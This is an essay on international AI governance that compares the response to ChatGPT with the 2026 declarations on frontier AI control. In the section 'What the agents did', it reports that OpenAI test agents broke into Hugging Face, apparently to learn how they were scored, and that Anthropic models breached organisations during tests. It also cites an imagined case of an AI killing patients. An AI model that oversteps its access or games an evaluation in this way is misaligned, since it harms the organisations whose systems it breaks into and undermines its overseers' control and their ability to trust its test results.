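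The size of a disaster does not predict the response. The failure of a small bank in Cologne helped to create a lasting committee, while a pandemic that killed millions produced an incomplete agreement. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo as saying "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". MacDougall thinks that timing, public pressure, media coverage and the way shocks combine also matter.

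Capability shocks have the same selection problem, and ChatGPT is not the only one that new rules or institutions followed. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Eleven months later, the Council of Europe opened a binding ban on human cloning for signature, although nobody had cloned a human being or been hurt. The ban came into force in 2001. A treaty on outer space also followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, though that took ten years. Binding rules can therefore follow a capability shock, but human cloning was easier to restrict than frontier AI because almost no company had a financial stake in it.

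### Other reasons for weak AI bodies

The AI bodies may be weak because there was no disaster, but rivalry between the United States and China is another possible reason. American and Soviet rivalry ruined the Atomic Energy Commission, yet the same two governments joined the notification convention during the Cold War. Rivals apparently find it easier to agree to report accidents than to accept inspections, which would expose the secrets that Wilkinson and colleagues say China won't give up.

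Rivalry also can't directly explain why bodies without China are weak, because the G7 and the Network consist of friendly governments that could have made binding promises to one another. It works better as an indirect explanation, since American officials worry that rules will slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. The other members can't bind American companies without the US government's help.

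Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 explains some later setbacks, including the American refusal to sign in Paris and the vote against the UN panel's members. It does not explain the original design, because governments had already made the Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration and the Network voluntary while Joe Biden was president. Reluctance to regulate was already widespread by then. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Biden's own executive order placed few binding limits on model development, and that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's rules on foundation models.

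A better explanation is that companies control most of the knowledge about frontier models. The British and American institutes have to ask for access to a model, whereas a bank supervisor can demand to see a bank's books. The institutes also have far less money than the developers they test. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain's initial £100 million for its institute, spread over two years, was less than the major developers spend in a week. Even a treaty wouldn't help much if the governments enforcing it couldn't find out what a model can do.

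This explanation is compatible with the argument about disasters. Banks also know more than their supervisors, but past failures led legislators to give supervisors legal powers over banks. A serious AI disaster might persuade national legislators to do the same for AI, and an international body could then combine those powers, as the Basel Committee did. That would be slower than signing a treaty within months, and it would depend on what American legislators decided.

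The AI bodies may also be young. Four years after Herstatt, the Basel Committee had produced principles on foreign branches but was still ten years from a capital standard. By comparison, the AI bodies aren't doing badly. But AI models have changed much more since 2022 than banks did between 1974 and 1978, so four years without binding rules may matter more.

Companies' control over access seems the most important of these explanations, because it would limit even a treaty that every country signed. American reluctance comes next, since most of the leading developers are American. Neither depends entirely on whether a disaster has happened, although a disaster could weaken both.

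### Would people have recognised an AI disaster?

Some campaigners doubt that a disaster would help them without years of preparation. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients to minimise costs and suffering. The first hospitals affected blame a power cut or a faulty update. Lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest, and the next such event shocks them less.

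Elmore thinks confusion is the normal outcome, because an event moves people to act only if they already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next. Her evidence is thin, mainly that imagined case and her own experience. She calls ChatGPT a good warning shot because almost everyone had believed that computers couldn't talk like that, and her shock at it led her to leave her job and start campaigning. It was a poor warning shot by the stricter criteria of *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which include a backlash.

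Chernobyl partly supports her. The Soviet government tried to play down the accident, but workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation within two days, and scientists could trace it to its source. AI leaves no such trace, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a pathogen designed with a model's help might look no different from a natural one, and that its maker could spread the work over several accounts and models. Governments would probably respond by preparing for pandemics, perhaps with more help from AI, without regulating frontier models.

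Visible disruption can draw more attention than technical sophistication. The same post compares attacks on Ukraine's power grid, one of which cut electricity to about 230,000 people in 2015, with the ransomware attack on America's Colonial Pipeline in 2021. The Ukrainian attacks were more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security world. The pipeline attack caused fuel shortages and panic buying and prompted a White House response, though the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. Even an attack like that may not lead to limits on AI, because companies can argue that defenders need better models too.

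The kind of disaster would have mattered as much as its size. If AI trading programs had caused a market crash in 2023, the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee would have been ready to act, but they would probably have written rules for banks. If criminals had used AI to shut down hospitals, national cyber agencies would have led the response. Only a disaster that people clearly traced to the AI model itself would have been a reason to regulate its developer, and no international agency had the job of doing so.

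On this evidence, a disaster soon after ChatGPT would probably have produced strict emergency rules in some countries and possibly a narrow treaty on reporting incidents. An international inspectorate would have been much less likely. A useful response should be more likely now that several governments have staff who know how to test frontier models. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the safety institutes formal duties in a crisis, so that they can do more than study risks. The Network's founding statement did not assign it any crisis duties.

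## Did the AI incidents of 2026 bring about what ChatGPT had not?

The incidents of 2026 led governments to ask for more than they had in 2023, and to ask sooner, but had not led to a binding international rule by early December. AI agents had broken into the systems of several organisations. In the following months, some governments called for mandatory testing and a possible new institution, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and ten companies promised that they would be able to shut down their models.

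### What the agents did

In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity work broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

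On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case in September. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists an Australian government data portal among the sites that OpenAI's agents hacked.

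These incidents come closer to a warning shot than ChatGPT's release did. No catastrophe followed, but the agents did on a small scale what people who worry about losing control of AI had predicted. Holly Elmore expected confusion over the cause to weaken the effect of such an event. Here OpenAI identified the cause within days, and both the company and outside investigators published accounts. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still not know the cause. A sceptic can also blame the developers' careless security, as the UN panel partly did.

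In late November, hackers forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If he is right, people probably used AI as a weapon, which is a different danger from AI agents acting without orders.

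### From Evian to the Call for Control

The year's diplomacy on frontier AI started before the public knew about any of these incidents. Leaders of the G7, which does not include China, met the heads of AI companies at Evian on 17 June, a month before Hugging Face's disclosure. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) presents a November meeting in Paris as a continuation of the one at Evian. Governments and companies signed a text in Paris that cites Evian as groundwork but does not name any promise made there.

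On 21 September, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders of Norway and Finland head the list of signatories, which also includes those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan signed too, two months after signing the founding agreement of China's AI organisation. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

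The leaders asked for different things from different groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses "capability thresholds".

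The last request goes well beyond anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It would give governments a role when a model crosses one of the danger thresholds that companies promised at Seoul.

However, the leaders committed themselves to very little. They directed their demand for mandatory testing at companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory. Most of the signatories also have no leading developer on their territory, so they gave up little by making the demand. The EU is different because its AI Act already applies to any company that sells a frontier model there.

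### The Security Council and the American deals

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council at its 23 September meeting on AI, the Associated Press reported. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) introduces the French foreign minister's account of the events there as unprecedented.

The United States, China, Britain and France had stayed out of the Call for Control, but all four are permanent members of the Security Council. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, and it can discuss military AI, which the General Assembly had excluded from the UN panel's work. But any permanent member can veto a resolution. Governments later cited the meeting in Paris, but they cited no resolution from it.

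Two days after the Council met, the United States and China announced an agreement during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements. Both describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House uses Donald Trump's term "super intelligence", while Beijing writes "AI". The American statement promised another exchange by November, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports. Neither government committed in these statements to test a model, restrain a developer or report any particular kind of event.

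The channel could still be useful. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. A phone line might help, but the investor Stephen Wu points out in the same article that the details matter, including who answers at each end and whether the two sides have defined an "incident".

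Trump and Xi planned to develop the idea further at a Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said beforehand that he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

At home, the Trump administration chose a voluntary arrangement with companies. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit noted that it has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

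The accord includes some of the leading developers missing from the Paris Call, and it commits companies to hiring an auditor, which is easier to check than "supporting" evaluation. But the companies made their promises to one government, and other countries get no right to see what the auditors find.

### The Paris Call

President Macron brought about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers together on 9 November, many of them by video. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting declaration that day, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

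All but one of the six governments, France, had already signed the Call for Control. Fifteen of the 20 countries that had signed it in September, including Germany, Spain and Australia, were missing. In exchange, Macron gained the companies' agreement, and the text had become milder in several places. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives the full text.

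| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Signatories recognise the value of stronger reporting |
| International institution | Explore one that sets standards and enables verification | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
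| Shutting models down | No provision | Developers promise mechanisms for doing so |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Governments promise confidential channels |

The most interesting addition is the shutdown promise, which requires developers to be able to restrict, pause or stop models "including during training and internal use". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered them. The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have already downloaded.

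ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the French presidency called the declaration the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim seems overstated, since companies from several continents had already signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. In Paris, though, governments and companies signed the same text.

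### How many governments signed?

Published counts differ for both declarations. The Finnish list of 21 September has 20 countries and the Commission, while Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later, when the Dutch government published the statement. The Call was open to new names, so another country may have joined overnight. A simpler explanation is that Stanciuc may have counted leaders instead of countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed, making 21 national leaders from 20 countries.

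The Paris figures are harder to reconcile. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch version, published the next morning, lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but only nine companies, because it omits Japan's Sakana AI.

Those nine countries are France and the eight whose leaders attended, so Dutch officials may have copied an attendance list. An attendance list doesn't explain the companies, because Sakana AI attended and three of the companies on the Dutch list did not. Alternatively, the three extra countries could have signed overnight. But Stanciuc still counted six on the evening of 10 November, and the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Burnham joining a call, not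 signing a declaration. So six is the safer number for the first two days.

### Britain's plan for the G20

On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth, more a hope than a rule, is that the public can be confident AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

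The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Japan, none of which signed the September Call. That could make a G20 compact more important than the Paris Call, but harder to agree on. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

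Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Rishi Sunak also held off regulating developers in 2023 while hosting a summit.

British ministers are more willing to legislate on cybersecurity. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and after the attack on the pensions ministry the government said it would review whether government services should also follow the new rules. The recent Budget set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Britain also focused on its own defences after WannaCry.

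### Incidents, capabilities or warnings?

In the Call for Control, leaders gave the incidents as a reason, writing that they had recently seen AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They then cited scientists and executives who warn that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks. They also mentioned the rapid development of frontier models. The wording alone doesn't show which of these three causes was the most important.

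The dates partly answer this question. The known incidents became public in July, so they can't explain why G7 leaders were already meeting AI executives at Evian in June. Improving models and the companies' own concerns are more likely reasons. Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, nine days before the Call, and twenty governments would normally need longer than that to agree a text. The incidents are therefore a better explanation than the essay for the Call's timing.

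Capabilities are more prominent in the later documents. The Paris Call mentions the "growing autonomy" of models and the loss of control, but no particular incident. Burnham's main concern on 30 November was that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes his exchange with MPs, in which he quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute's staff wrote that this use of AI appears to be speeding up development and that how far it will go is "highly uncertain". The attack on the pensions ministry came up mainly in relation to Britain's own defences.

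These causes overlap. The July attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into a company together, was both a capability shock and a warning shot, because people learned what the agents can do as well as what can go wrong. Some of the executives giving the warnings also ran the companies whose agents were responsible. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* mentions both the hacks and recent progress in mathematics as background to the Paris Call.

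The incidents probably explain the content of the demands better than they explain why governments acted. Incident reporting appears in the Call, the US–China agreement, the Paris Call and Burnham's guardrails. The G7 code had already asked developers to share such information in 2023, as one of eleven actions, but in 2026 incident reporting became a central demand. The US–China agreement may have been timed to Xi's visit, and Britain's turn to chair the G20 would have come anyway, as Japan's turn to chair the G7 did in 2023.

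### How 2026 compares with 2023

| | After ChatGPT | After the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 months to the Hiroshima Process, 11 to Bletchley | About 2 months from the first disclosure to the Call and the US–China agreement, under 4 to the Paris Call |
| Membership | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley | 20 countries and the Commission on the Call, 6 countries on the Paris Call |
| United States and China | Both signed at Bletchley | Agreed only with each other |
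| Main demands | Study the risks; test models by agreement | Mandatory testing, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms, perhaps an institution |
| Legal force | None | None |
| New arrangements | A summit series and safety institutes | A bilateral dialogue and incident channel |

The response in 2026 was faster, but the comparison slightly favours it because leaders can sign a one-page statement much faster than they can organise a summit or hire staff for an institute. Leaders in 2026 also had existing texts to borrow from, as governments did after Chernobyl.

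Membership was weaker in 2026 than at Bletchley, where the United States and China agreed with 26 other countries about the danger of frontier AI. In 2026 the governments making the strongest demands were mostly ones without leading developers, while the United States and China dealt with each other separately. This seriously weakens any rule that would have to apply to OpenAI or DeepSeek. But a working incident channel between the two countries would be of more practical use than their signatures on the Bletchley Declaration.

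Reporting also looks like the easiest subject for a future treaty, as it was after Chernobyl. Nobody had published a draft AI treaty of that kind by early December 2026. Someone who thinks only a crisis produces strong rules could reply that the incidents were too mild, and the evidence from 2026 can't refute that.

### What the new texts take from the older bodies

The Paris Call names the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork and promises a common evaluation framework "building on existing frameworks". It also recognises that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and access across regions.

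This is the clearest evidence so far that the bodies created after ChatGPT made the 2026 response easier. Governments could refer evaluation methods to a network of testing institutes, which did not exist in early 2023, and the Network already had a guidance document to offer. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, drew on her country's AI safety institute when she called for more technical exchange after the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Burnham offered to open Britain's institute to other countries.

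However, the signatories did not give the Network money, staff or authority. Only France and Canada among them are members in their own right. Finland and the Netherlands take part through the EU, and Norway and Bahrain don't take part.

They also promised a public repository for the non-sensitive results of evaluations, which could include test protocols and risk assessments. That would partly settle the Network's open question about how much testers should publish. The repository would work best with American results, but the United States has not signed, and White House officials had told the American institute in June to stop publishing its assessments.

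### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks so, and that it says the declaration has no shared risk limits. The declaration doesn't require companies to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to release, or governments to object if a company releases a model that has them. Libnanews notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions.

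The wording supports this criticism. Developers will back independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could reasonably read that as permission to carry on as before. Signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised. This is a promise to obey the law in the EU, and means very little in a country without such standards. The Seoul commitments were tougher in that they included a promise to stop.

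The official versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification. In the Élysée's version and the Dutch text, signatories list verification among the subjects that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same sentence without the word "verification".

Defenders can point out that California and the EU later wrote parts of the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into law, and that the Basel Committee's voluntary standards spread widely. Neither precedent fits perfectly, because Basel's members could give orders to their banks, while the six Paris governments have no power over American developers beyond what EU law gives three of them. The promises on shutdowns and whistleblowers are specific enough for legislators to copy. If no legislators do, CeSIA's description will be hard to dispute.

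### Should there be one global overseer?

The leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. In practice, it would need the consent of the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models. Without them, it would mostly oversee countries that build few of these models. American officials had already rejected international authority over AI in February, both at the UN and in New Delhi.

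There are also objections of principle. Takaichi stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argued in 2025 for a network of overlapping institutions rather than a single central one. If several institutes test models, one can catch another's mistake, and a government that blocks one forum can't block them all. A single body could also come under the influence of the companies or governments it depends on for information.

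The argument for a central body is strongest where incidents cross borders. The UN panel warned that nobody sees enough of them to spot every pattern, and separate reporting systems would have the same problem unless they shared their data. That is a good reason to collect incident reports in one place, but a much weaker reason to put one organisation in charge of approving models.

The nuclear conventions roughly divide the work between the IAEA, which receives states' reports of serious accidents and passes them on, and national regulators, which stay in charge of reactors. An AI version could start with the reports that signatories of the Paris Call want to share, but it would also need reports from the United States and China, which so far have agreed only to inform each other.
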